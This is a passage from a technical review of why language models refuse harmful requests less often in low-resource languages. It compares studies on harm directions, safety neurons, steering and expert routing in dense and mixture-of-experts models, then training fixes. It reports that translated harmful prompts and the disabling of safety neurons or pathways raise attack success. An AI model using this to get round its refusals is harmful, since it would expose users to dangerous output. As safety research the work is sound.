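| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), even though the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues also scored Japanese, Korean and Russian. Across all eight languages, the rank correlation between separation and compliance is about −0.8 in Gemma but only −0.2 in Qwen. Poor separation can therefore explain the pattern in Gemma, but not the results for Yoruba in Llama and Qwen.

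Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that are compact but poorly separated from the harmless ones. The explanation still fails, because how easily two groups can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to their spread. If every prompt in the example's second language scored within 0.3 of its group's average, the harmful prompts would score between 3.0 and 3.6 and the harmless ones between 0.5 and 1.1. The groups would be perfectly separated, yet the model would refuse none of the harmful prompts, since none reaches the refusal threshold of 4. A silhouette score cannot detect this kind of failure, because it does not depend on where the groups lie relative to that threshold.

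### Harm that is readable but not acted on

Aziz and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the same three dense models, using an extended version of Wang and colleagues' prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

They calculated a single harm direction from ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in every language. They measured how well the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model seldom refused. The models therefore often represent harm in low-resource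 languages in a form shared with high-resource ones, but do not refuse as a result.

Harmful prompts also scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the second language of the example. If the model refuses only above a certain score, this shift would produce a safety gap even where separation is good. Steering results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. Adding the harm direction raised refusal in low-resource languages, but refusal peaked at a higher steering strength than in high-resource languages.

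The shift explains only some of the failures. Aziz and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts, gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and added the harm direction only when it labelled a prompt as harmful. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still did not refuse. It had recognised 68% of those that Qwen still did not refuse, so Qwen had failed to refuse them even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about equally between the two causes. The link between recognising harm and refusing can therefore itself be weak, at least in Qwen and Llama.

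The study's title overstates its evidence. A downward shift in scores is a change in how the model represents harm, and the study's conclusion is only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. The high AUCs may also come partly from differences in topic or style, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. On two other safety benchmarks, the best classifier for Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90, while a similar classifier for Llama reached between 0.56 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The evidence that harm is readable in every language is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for Llama.

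### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' tests on one dense model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to see whether Yoruba was an isolated exception. Adding the English refusal direction had these effects on compliance with harmful prompts.

| Language | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 23 | 96% |
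| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 49 | 53% |

Ivanova describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, since the model still answered over 40% of harmful prompts. But steering changed the outcome for about twice as many prompts in these languages as in Belarusian, where the model had answered few harmful prompts before steering. It also roughly halved compliance, as it had for Yoruba in Gemma. The model seldom refuses in Bashkir and Tajik on its own, but it can therefore produce many refusals in them when it receives the English signal. Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that adding more of this signal might have produced more refusals, though it might also have made the model refuse harmless requests.

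A high starting rate causes the opposite problem in the removal test. Compliance in Tajik is already 92%, so it can rise by 8 points at most, and a small rise could hide a strong effect. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the change by the largest possible rise:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

With the English direction, compliance in Tajik rose from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is 7.1 of the 8.0 points available, so Δ is about 0.89, even though the raw change looks negligible. The correction can also prevent overestimates. With the Tajik direction, compliance in Tajik was 92.0% both before and after, so Δ is 0, although the final figure alone would suggest successful transfer. Corrected values for Bashkir and Tajik are imprecise, however. With 572 prompts per language, the 8 points left in Tajik are about 46 prompts, so a change of 5 prompts moves Δ by about 0.1. She calculates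 the correction only for removal. In the addition test compliance falls, so the limit is 0%, and a high starting rate leaves more room for change.

In Ivanova's results, the Tajik direction carries less signal than the English one, but it still has large effects on refusal in Belarusian (Δ of about 0.63) and English (0.30). Neither language has a high starting rate that could distort these effects. Ivanova nevertheless concludes that, once the ceiling is taken into account, directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. This holds for the Bashkir direction in English (Δ = 0.01) and for both directions in their own languages.

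Difference-in-means probably gives weak directions for languages in which the model rarely refuses. If the model processes most harmful Bashkir prompts much as it processes harmless ones, the average activations for the two groups are close together, and chance differences between the prompts make up more of the estimated direction. Suppose the activations vary in many dimensions, and call a typical prompt's distance from its group's average the spread. With 128 prompts in each group, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the true one if the true averages differ by half the spread, but only about 0.62 if they differ by a tenth of it. Discarding harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, as Wang and colleagues do, could make the estimate worse in Bashkir and Tajik by leaving very few prompts to average.

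The silhouette scores are consistent with this account. They were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The 95% confidence intervals for English, Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir are all separate, except that those for Tajik and Bashkir just touch. Yoruba has both poor separation and high compliance in this larger Qwen model, unlike in Llama and the smaller Qwen model.

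At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with it. Only Belarusian was closely aligned with English at that layer. The similarity peaked at other layers, about 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. She takes this as a sign that the model represents refusal at a different depth in these languages. The peaks may also be partly due to chance, because they are the highest values among many layers and token positions, and her confidence intervals cover compliance and silhouette scores but not the directions. Extracting the Bashkir direction twice from different prompts, as Yoo and colleagues did for Swahili, would help settle this.

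### Safety neurons shared with English

A direction describes the combined activity of many parts of a model, so two languages could share a direction but compute it with different weights. This matters for transfer because training changes weights. Zhang and colleagues compared the individual parts, which they call neurons, in two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each neuron is a single row of the query, key or value matrix in an attention layer, or a single column of the layer's output matrix.

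To measure a neuron's importance for a prompt, they compare the model's output embedding with and without that neuron:

importance = ‖output with the neuron − output without it‖

They average this over 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and, separately, over 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. In each layer, they take the top 3% of neurons for each set, then subtract the ordinary set from the jailbreak set. What remains is the language's safety neurons. For example, if the top neurons were 4, 9, 17 and 30 for jailbreaks and 4, 9, 17 and 52 for ordinary requests, neuron 30 would be the only safety neuron. They repeat this in seven languages, and the safety neurons that a language shares with English are simply the intersection of the two sets:

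shared neurons = safety neurons of the language ∩ safety neurons of English

The set of shared neurons differs from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in tokens, word forms and grammar, which may require different neurons to connect each language to the same mechanism. Languages with more shared neurons also had lower attack success rates. Sharing may not be the cause, because a model that understands a language better might both use more of the same neurons and refuse more often.

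Disabling all of a language's safety neurons made both models much less safe, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed little. Disabling only the neurons shared with English had a smaller effect, though still well above that of its random control. It raised attack success by between about a sixth and a little over a third as much as disabling the full set did. This comparison is approximate because only the full-set average includes English.

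Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable and conclude that safety in other languages relies mainly on the neurons shared with English. But disabling the remaining neurons as well made the effect several times larger, so some of the neurons outside the English set may also contribute to refusal in their own language. The larger effect could instead come from the greater number of neurons disabled, or from redundancy among the neurons. Disabling only the language-specific neurons would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. They suggest that those neurons handle surface features of the language.

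The random control is also weak. Most neurons matter little for any prompt, so a random sample contains few important ones. Disabling neurons that are equally important for ordinary requests would be a stricter test of whether the selected neurons have a special role in safety.

The reported sizes also make it unclear which neurons the set contains. The jailbreak and ordinary sets overlap by more than 90%, so the subtraction should leave less than 0.3% of the attention neurons. Because attention holds about a sixth of Llama's parameters, that would be under 0.05% of the model. But in the training experiment described earlier, the English safety neurons made up 0.51% of the model. This is close to the size of the full top 3% of attention neurons, so the training may have used the set before the subtraction. If the disabling experiments also used that set, part of their effect may come from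 neurons that matter for every kind of request.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also reports partial sharing, with a moderate overlap in safety neurons across languages in a Qwen model that processes images as well as text. The overlap was greater when the risk was in the text than when it was mainly in the image, and safety neurons transferred better between similar languages. Miao and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues treat neurons as isolated units. Miao and colleagues' method identifies neurons that are active together and pass activity from layer to layer, then looks for pathways that languages share. This comes closer to describing a mechanism, because two languages could use some of the same neurons but connect them differently.

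### What could carry over to mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model could also have a harm direction in its residual stream that is parallel across languages, and neurons in its attention layers that contribute to refusal in several languages. Marbut and colleagues found that the residual stream in MoE models carries more of the refusal signal than single experts do, which makes it more plausible that directions like those Wang and colleagues reported exist there too. The distinction between recognising harm and acting on it should also apply to MoE models, since it does not depend on how the feed-forward layers work.

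Results from dense models cannot show whether languages in an MoE model share the experts that turn a harm signal into a refusal. The experts that a Thai prompt uses might respond to an added direction differently from those that an English prompt uses. Zhang and colleagues examined only attention, so their results cannot answer this question either. Miao and colleagues did examine feed-forward neurons, but a neuron that two languages share in a dense model might have no equivalent in an MoE model if the languages use different experts. Aziz and colleagues also caution that MoE models may use different mechanisms.

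Steering is also harder to interpret in an MoE model because it can change the routing. In the toy layer described at the start, the token (1, 2) goes to experts 1 and 2. Adding the direction (2, −1) gives (3, 1). The four experts' scores are then 1, 3, 1.5 and 2, so the router selects experts 2 and 4. If the model then refuses, the cause could be the new input to expert 2, the switch from expert 1 to expert 4, or both. Repeating the test with the original routing held fixed would show how much of the effect comes from the change of experts.

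## Refusal traced inside two multilingual mixture-of-experts models

Only one study, published by Kompella and Mahajan in August 2026, appears to have traced refusal across languages inside MoE models. They worked mainly on Sarvam-30B and repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They argue that Sarvam-30B detects harmful requests in all six languages they tested, and that the safety gap arises later, when the model turns that detection into a refusal. They suggest the cause may be experts near the output, which differ between English and the Indian languages. Their evidence for this cause is much weaker than their evidence that the languages share a representation of harm.

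### Sarvam-30B and the test prompts

The Indian company Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-30B from scratch and devoted a substantial part of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the model uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, and its router calculates weights with a sigmoid instead of a softmax. A sigmoid converts each expert's score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so a high score for one expert does not lower the weights of the others. The model card, *Sarvam-30B*, lists a scaling factor of 2.5 for the routed experts, which increases their influence relative to the shared expert.

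For safety training, the company built a dataset of general and India-specific risks, added jailbreak prompts found by automated attacks, and paired the prompts with safe answers. It does not state which languages the dataset covers. Sarvam-30B may have learned from refusals in Hindi or Tamil as well as English, so a safety gap in the model does not necessarily mean that English training failed to transfer.

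Kompella and Mahajan tested 100 harmful prompts from the TwinBreak collection, each paired with a similar harmless prompt, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The pairing limits the differences in topic and style that may have influenced some of the dense-model results.

The answers were labelled as refusals or compliance by two methods, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and a search for typical refusal phrases. They agreed on 38 of 39 sampled answers, but no one checked the labels by hand on a large scale. The paper gives no compliance rates by language for Sarvam-30B, so the size of the gap it tries to explain is unclear.

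### A harm direction that the languages share

To find where the model represents the language of a prompt, Kompella and Mahajan trained a simple classifier to identify it from the residual stream. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore contain much less information about the language than the layers at either end, although 40% is still more than twice chance.

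The model also represents harm similarly across languages in its middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction for each language using difference-in-means. At layer 11, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. Recalculating the directions from 500 random resamples of the prompt pairs changed these figures by only about 0.01, so chance differences between prompts are unlikely to explain the similarity.

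The directions differed more in length, which cosine similarity does not measure. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. The average harmful and harmless prompts were therefore 33–41% closer together in the Indian languages than in English. A classifier for harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

### Why harm and refusal have different directions

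Kompella and Mahajan used the model's answers to calculate a separate refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations when the model refuses and when it complies, taken at the point where it gives its verdict. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil, so the two are almost at right angles.

One reason is that directions taken at different token positions represent different things. In three dense models, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last token of a request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model later answered it. At the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request and mark the end of the user's message, activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. Directions taken from the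 two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

In the same study, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction therefore changed how the model judged the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it produce a negative reply.

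A change along one direction can cause a change along another even when the two are at right angles. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one that represents harm and one that makes the next token start a refusal. A harmful prompt raises the first by 4, and a late layer raises the second by 20 whenever the first is above 3. If refused and answered requests end up differing by (1, 20), that difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the harm direction (4, 0), even though the harm signal caused every refusal.

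Kompella and Mahajan also found that the length of the difference between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. They conclude that the model writes the refusal in its late layers. Part of the growth probably reflects scale, because the residual stream tends to get longer with depth and they describe layer 18 as an outlier in length. Dividing each difference by the length of the stream at that layer would show how much of the growth is specific to refusal.

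### Steering at every step of the answer

To test whether the harm signal causes refusals, Kompella and Mahajan first added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model. They tracked its effect with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Adding the direction raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at layer 10, 1.6 at layer 12 and 0.6 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.3 at layer 18.

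They conclude that one pass cannot carry the harm signal through to a refusal. But without steering, the log-probability of a refusal at the output was −38.4, a probability of about 2 in 100 quadrillion. The model was almost certain to write something else at that position, perhaps the start of its reasoning. The test therefore gives little evidence about positions where a refusal is a realistic option.

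Adding the direction at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50–78%). It also made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests (1–13%). A random direction of the same length led it to refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests, so most of the effect is specific to the harm direction. The intervals imply samples of about 40 harmful and 50 harmless requests across the five Indian languages, too few to compare one language with another.

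| Layer where the direction was added | Harmful requests recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The 80% at layer 10 comes from a separate comparison of layers. The main test gave 65% at the same layer and strength, which shows how much these small samples vary. Kompella and Mahajan take the drop after layer 10 as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. However, the steering may have become too weak to change the outcome even if the model had not yet committed. The added direction had a length of 4 at every layer, which was about 27% of the stream's usual length at layer 10 but probably a smaller share in later layers.

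Adding the refusal direction instead produced at most one refusal in five attempts. This fits the idea that the harm signal causes refusal and the refusal direction only accompanies it, though five attempts are weak evidence.

Sarvam-30B's reasoning complicates the comparison between languages, because 90–95% of it was in English script when the model answered in an Indian language. The logit lens showed words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. Steering could therefore work by changing the English reasoning before the answer. The parts of the model that write Hindi or Tamil might then only have to express a decision already reached in English. Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge that their account of how refusal develops during generation may not hold for models that do not reason first.

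### The parts that write and oppose refusal

Kompella and Mahajan then looked for the parts of Sarvam-30B that produce the late change, using two methods on requests that the model refused. The first, direct logit attribution, splits the score of a refusal token into one contribution from each attention or MoE block, which is possible because the final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added. The second multiplies each block's output by the rate at which the refusal score changes with that output, which also captures effects that pass through later layers.

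| Part of the model | Direct attribution | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| MoE block, layer 17 | −3.0 | Near 0 |
| MoE block, layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Attention, layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |

Both methods show that the last MoE block promotes refusal and the last attention block counteracts it, but their results differ for layer 17. Within the MoE blocks, most of the contribution to refusal came from the shared expert in layer 18 and a few experts in layers 15 and 16.

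Kompella and Mahajan tested which parts of the model could be used to repair it by changing those parts' outputs and measuring two effects. The first was the share of wrongly answered harmful requests that the model now refused. The second was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, on a set of English Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. A perplexity ratio of 2 means that perplexity has doubled compared with the unmodified model.

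| Intervention | Requests recovered | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the layer-18 attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the layer-18 MoE output | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the layer-18 shared expert's output | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove four selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |
| Add the harm direction at layer 10 | 65% | Not measured |

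Of the changes that worked, halving the attention output had the fewest side effects, and the model then refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the MoE output was tested on only six requests and produced degraded answers rather than clean refusals. Editing individual attention heads did not raise the refusal rate above the unmodified model's 3%, but most of those answers reached the length limit before the model either refused or complied.

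Kompella and Mahajan point out that the comparison is only indicative, because the recovery rates come from different sets of requests. The perplexity ratios were also measured only on English, so halving the attention output could damage the model's Tamil without affecting its ratio. Their remark that Sarvam's shared expert can change behaviour with little collateral damage conflicts with their result for tripling that expert's output. A smaller increase might work better, but they don't report results for one.

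These interventions can increase refusal, but they don't explain the safety gap. Kompella and Mahajan don't break down the results by language, and all the languages use the same attention weights. To show that attention causes the gap, they would have to find that it opposes refusal more strongly in the Indian languages than in English.

### The check on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Qwen3-30B-A3B also had a safety gap, with compliance rates of 28% in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The second attribution method again showed a late MoE block promoting refusal (a contribution of +10.2 at layer 47) and attention opposing it (−10.2 at layer 40). Direct attribution alone would have missed this opposition because it showed almost no effect from attention.

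The interventions worked less well. Weakening the opposing attention left perplexity unchanged, but the paper gives no recovery rate for it. Amplifying the MoE output across a band of layers raised refusal from 35% to 59% at best, and amplifying it more than threefold made the model's text incoherent. The 35% starting rate is well below the roughly 72% that 28% compliance would suggest, so this test probably used harder prompts or counted refusals differently.

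Kompella and Mahajan suggest that Qwen responded less because it has no shared expert to amplify on its own. Amplifying the routed experts together increases their entire output, not just the part that contributes to refusals. This explanation is doubtful, since amplifying Sarvam's shared expert did not produce refusals either.

The check supports the claim that more than one MoE model has a late push towards refusal that attention opposes. It did not test the claims about steering during generation, because Qwen answered without reasoning first. Kompella and Mahajan describe the right angle between the harm and refusal directions as model-specific, and they did not run the same tests on a second reasoning MoE model.

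### Experts associated with harm

In both models, the experts associated with harmful prompts are similar across languages in the middle layers and differ near the output. To identify these experts, Kompella and Mahajan recorded how much each model used each expert on each prompt. For every language and layer, they selected the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether the prompt was harmful. The ten can therefore include experts that the model uses less on harmful prompts.

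Two random sets of 10 experts out of 128 share 10 × 10 / 128 = 0.78 experts on average. If two sets of ten share s experts, their overlap is

s / (20 − s)

so the chance level is 0.78 / 19.22, or about 0.041. The same formula converts the overlaps measured in Sarvam-30B between English and the Indian languages into numbers of shared experts.

| Comparison | Expert overlap | Shared experts out of 10 |
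|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.041 | 0.8 |
| Harm, layer 11 | 0.43 | 6.0 |
| Harm, layer 18 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| Category of harm, layer 18 | 0.117 | 2.1 |

Each Indian language shared five to seven of its ten experts with English at layer 11, but only zero to two at layer 18. Two random sets would share two or fewer about 97% of the time, so the overlap at layer 18 is consistent with chance. The last row uses experts that respond to the category of harm within harmful prompts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, overlap also peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance level at the output.

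### Whether late routing explains the gap

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the low overlap might explain the gap, which would fit the idea that safety training misses some languages' experts. The low overlap could also reflect a general difference in routing, since Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing near the output differs between languages for all kinds of text. Two languages that rarely use the same experts cannot share many of the experts associated with harm.

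Kompella and Mahajan answer by pointing to the overlap of 0.117 for the category of harm, almost three times the chance level. This shows that English and the Indian languages share some experts at layer 18, so complete separation cannot explain the low overlap for harm. However, the difference is between about two shared experts and half of one, and the paper gives no confidence interval for either. A better baseline would be the overlap between all the experts that two languages often use at that layer.

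Chance-level overlap can also occur when experts are selected unreliably. If no expert at layer 18 had any connection with harm, the ten strongest of 128 correlations would still be above about 0.12 by chance with 200 prompts per language, and each language would get a different ten. The large overlap at layer 11 shows that the method can find stable sets there, but the link between routing and harm may be weaker at layer 18.

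A simple check would be to split the English prompts into two halves and select ten experts from each. If the two English sets also shared fewer than one expert at layer 18, the result would not be evidence of differences between languages. Kompella and Mahajan report no such check for any language.

The paper also doesn't specify whether expert use was recorded while the model was reading the prompt, writing the answer, or both. This matters most in the last layer, where the experts' output for most prompt tokens has no effect on the answer. An average over the prompt would therefore mostly measure expert use that could not have affected the refusal.

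Even a reliable difference in routing would not show that routing affects refusal. *RARE* (2026) found that routing differed much less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than between refusals to different requests. Rewording translation or coding tasks so that the model would refuse them also left their routing very similar. These comparisons did not involve different languages, but they suggest that routing depends mainly on what a text is about. Marbut and colleagues' results, described earlier, are another reason not to infer an expert's role in refusal from its use on harmful prompts.

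Two of Kompella and Mahajan's results are evidence against late routing as the main cause. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 restored refusal for 65% of the wrongly answered requests in the Indian languages, without retraining any expert. The late experts can therefore help produce a refusal in most of these cases when the harm signal is strong enough. The shared expert at layer 18, one of the main contributors to refusal, also processes every token in every language.

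Late routing could still matter for the 35% of requests that steering did not recover. Steering may also have changed which late experts the router selected. The study did not change the routing directly or hold it fixed during steering. The case for a routing explanation would be much stronger if forcing Hindi answers through the experts used for English refusals made refusals more common.

### Whether the gap lies in detection or in writing the refusal

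Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm, but whether this is right depends on what counts as detection. Sarvam-30B clearly represents harm in the Indian languages, and does so along nearly the same direction as in English. But a model may not refuse unless that signal is also strong enough.

The shorter harm directions in the Indian languages suggest a weaker signal. For example, if harmless prompts scored 0 on average and the model refused any prompt scoring above 30, it would refuse the average harmful prompt in English (37.4) but not in the Indian languages (22 to 25). Kompella and Mahajan describe the stronger English signal as a head start that foreshadows the gap, but they do not test how much of the gap it explains.

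The steering result fits this account and the paper's own equally well, since steering strengthens a weak signal. It cannot show whether the amount added matched the shortfall. Judging by the strength of the steering, the stream's usual length at layer 10 was about 15, and two averages of that length can be at most 30 apart. The distance of 37.4 must therefore come from another layer or token position, which the paper does not identify.

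Refusals also tended to have a stronger harm signal than compliant answers. Kompella and Mahajan measure the separation with Cohen's d (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups), which peaked at 0.95 at layer 9. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random refusal would have a higher harm score than a random compliant answer about 75% of the time. But if the compliant answers include replies to harmless prompts, much of this separation reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

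Wang and colleagues proposed a related explanation for dense models, which is that harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together outside English. The lengths in Sarvam-30B are not enough to tell whether the two groups overlap more in the Indian languages, because overlap also depends on how much the prompts within each group vary. The 7-point difference in classifier accuracy suggests slightly worse separation, but the study reports no silhouette scores that would allow a direct comparison.

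Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that, in dense models at least, the later stages still work. They calculated the difference between harmful prompts the model had answered and those it had refused. When they subtracted this difference from the answered prompts, the model refused nearly all of them. They also note that they analyzed the layer where refusal is triggered, which comes after the model has identified the harm, so even their account doesn't place the fault entirely in the first recognition of harm.

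The Sarvam-30B results are closest to those of Aziz and colleagues, who also found a harm signal that was readable but weaker in some languages. They describe this as a failure to act on harm, which is more similar to weak detection than it seems, because in both cases the signal can be recognisable but too weak to trigger a refusal.

Miao and colleagues argue that refusal often fails between detecting a harmful request and writing the response, because harmful requests in languages other than English often don't activate the neuron pathways that produce refusals. To test whether the pathways shared with English matter, they replaced the activations of the neurons in those pathways with their averages on harmless prompts. In the dense model Qwen3-8B, this raised the average attack success rate on the non-English portion of AdvBench-x from 32.5% to 91.7%, while altering an equal number of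 random pathways in the same way left it at 32.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the shared pathways' activations raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

These results show that refusals in other languages depend partly on components shared with English, but not why some requests fail to activate those components. The connection might be faulty, or the harm signal might be too weak to activate it. In Qwen3-8B, disrupting only the shared pathways did more damage than disrupting all of a language's safety pathways, which raised the rate to 82.7%. The size of the effect therefore does not directly measure how much each pathway contributes.

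So far, there is more direct evidence that Sarvam-30B complies more often in Indian languages than in English because of a weak harm signal than because of missing late experts. Strengthening the signal restored most refusals, and no one has tested the effect of changing the experts. A sharper test would raise the harm signal in each Indian language only to its English level. If compliance then fell to the English rate, signal strength would explain the gap. Any remaining gap would suggest a difference in how the model turns the signal into a refusal.

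## Ways to extend safety training to more languages

A model that refuses harmful requests in English but not in Hindi may have a harm signal that is too weak in Hindi, or it may process Hindi with experts that English training missed. Training on harmful requests and refusals in Hindi could fix either problem, because it updates the parts of the model used for Hindi. But good answers in many languages are expensive to produce, and ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that need less data in each language or change less of the model. The studies below tested the safety methods only on dense models. RA-MoE is designed for MoE models, but it has been tested on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, not on refusal.

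### New training signals

MPO (Zhao et al., 2025) trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful, as DPO does. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) describe MPO's objective as reducing the difference between the rewards in English and in a lower-resource language. For example, if the reward for the safe answer exceeds the reward for the harmful one by 5 in English but only by 1 in Bengali, training pushes the Bengali gap towards 5.

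MPO's results are uneven. Qin and colleagues found that it lowered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 11.8%, while plain DPO lowered it to 8.4%. MPO did much better than DPO in Swahili (14.9% against 53.3%). It also damaged general ability less, leaving the MMMLU score at 47.9%, close to the original 48.2%. But MPO raised the attack success rate in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%, even though Bengali was one of the training languages.

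Zhang and colleagues report a lower average for MPO on Llama 3.1 8B (5.1%), as do Miao and colleagues (6.2%). These results are probably not independent, because the two papers list identical MPO scores, to the second decimal, for English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, even though their scores for the original model differ widely.

Qin and colleagues' own method, multilingual self-distillation, needs harmful requests in several languages but no answers to them. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher, which stays frozen, receives a request in Bengali, the same request in English, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali request. Training reduces the difference between their next-token probabilities, so the student learns to respond as the model would if it also had the English version. The loss is the average over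 the answer's tokens of

w_t × D_KL(student ‖ teacher)

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and w_t is a weight for token t. To get the weight, Qin and colleagues multiply a measure of the teacher's certainty by 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the token the teacher rates most likely. They then rescale the weights to average 1 over the answer.

For example, suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at two positions. At the start of the answer, the teacher prefers "Sorry" and the student gives that token a probability of 10%, so the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. Later, the teacher prefers a comma and the student gives it 95%, so the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the student would have departed from the refusal.

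Training the student, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, this way on its own answers reduced its average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The MMMLU score stayed at 48.2%, and accuracy on MGSM rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. Without the token weights, the average attack success rate was 3.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the teacher's extra information. On Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 21.7% to 10.0%. The Swahili rate fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%, and without Swahili the final average would be 3.6%. In the version that trains on the teacher's answers instead, most of the remaining Swahili failures were invalid answers, not unsafe ones.

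The results depend heavily on what extra information the teacher receives. When it received the English request but no instruction to reason in English, LLaMA's attack success rate was 7.0% and its MMMLU score fell to 30.3%. When it received a ready-made refusal with neither of these, the attack success rate was 11.6% and the MMMLU score was 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a ready-made refusal teaches a shortcut instead of transferring the model's own judgement of the request.

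Generating answers for the same training set would cost an estimated $650 for supervised fine-tuning, $1,200 for DPO or MPO, and nothing for self-distillation. These figures leave out the cost of translating the requests, because the collection already contained translations. Self-distillation also needs a model that already refuses reliably in the teacher's language, since otherwise there is little to transfer. The main experiments do not measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because the method trains on harmful requests.

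MPO and self-distillation should suit MoE models reasonably well. When an MoE model processes a Bengali request and its answer, training can update the experts that the router selects for Bengali, without anyone having to identify them in advance.

### Training only selected parameters

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach. As described earlier, they trained only the attention neurons that matter most for refusing in English, using English prompts and refusals together with their translations. If m is 1 for the selected parameters and 0 for all others, each training step is

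θ ← θ − η (m × gradient)

With everything else frozen, the model can learn to refuse in Bengali only by adjusting parts that already contribute to refusal in English. After training, English and the other languages shared more safety neurons, as Zhang and colleagues had intended.

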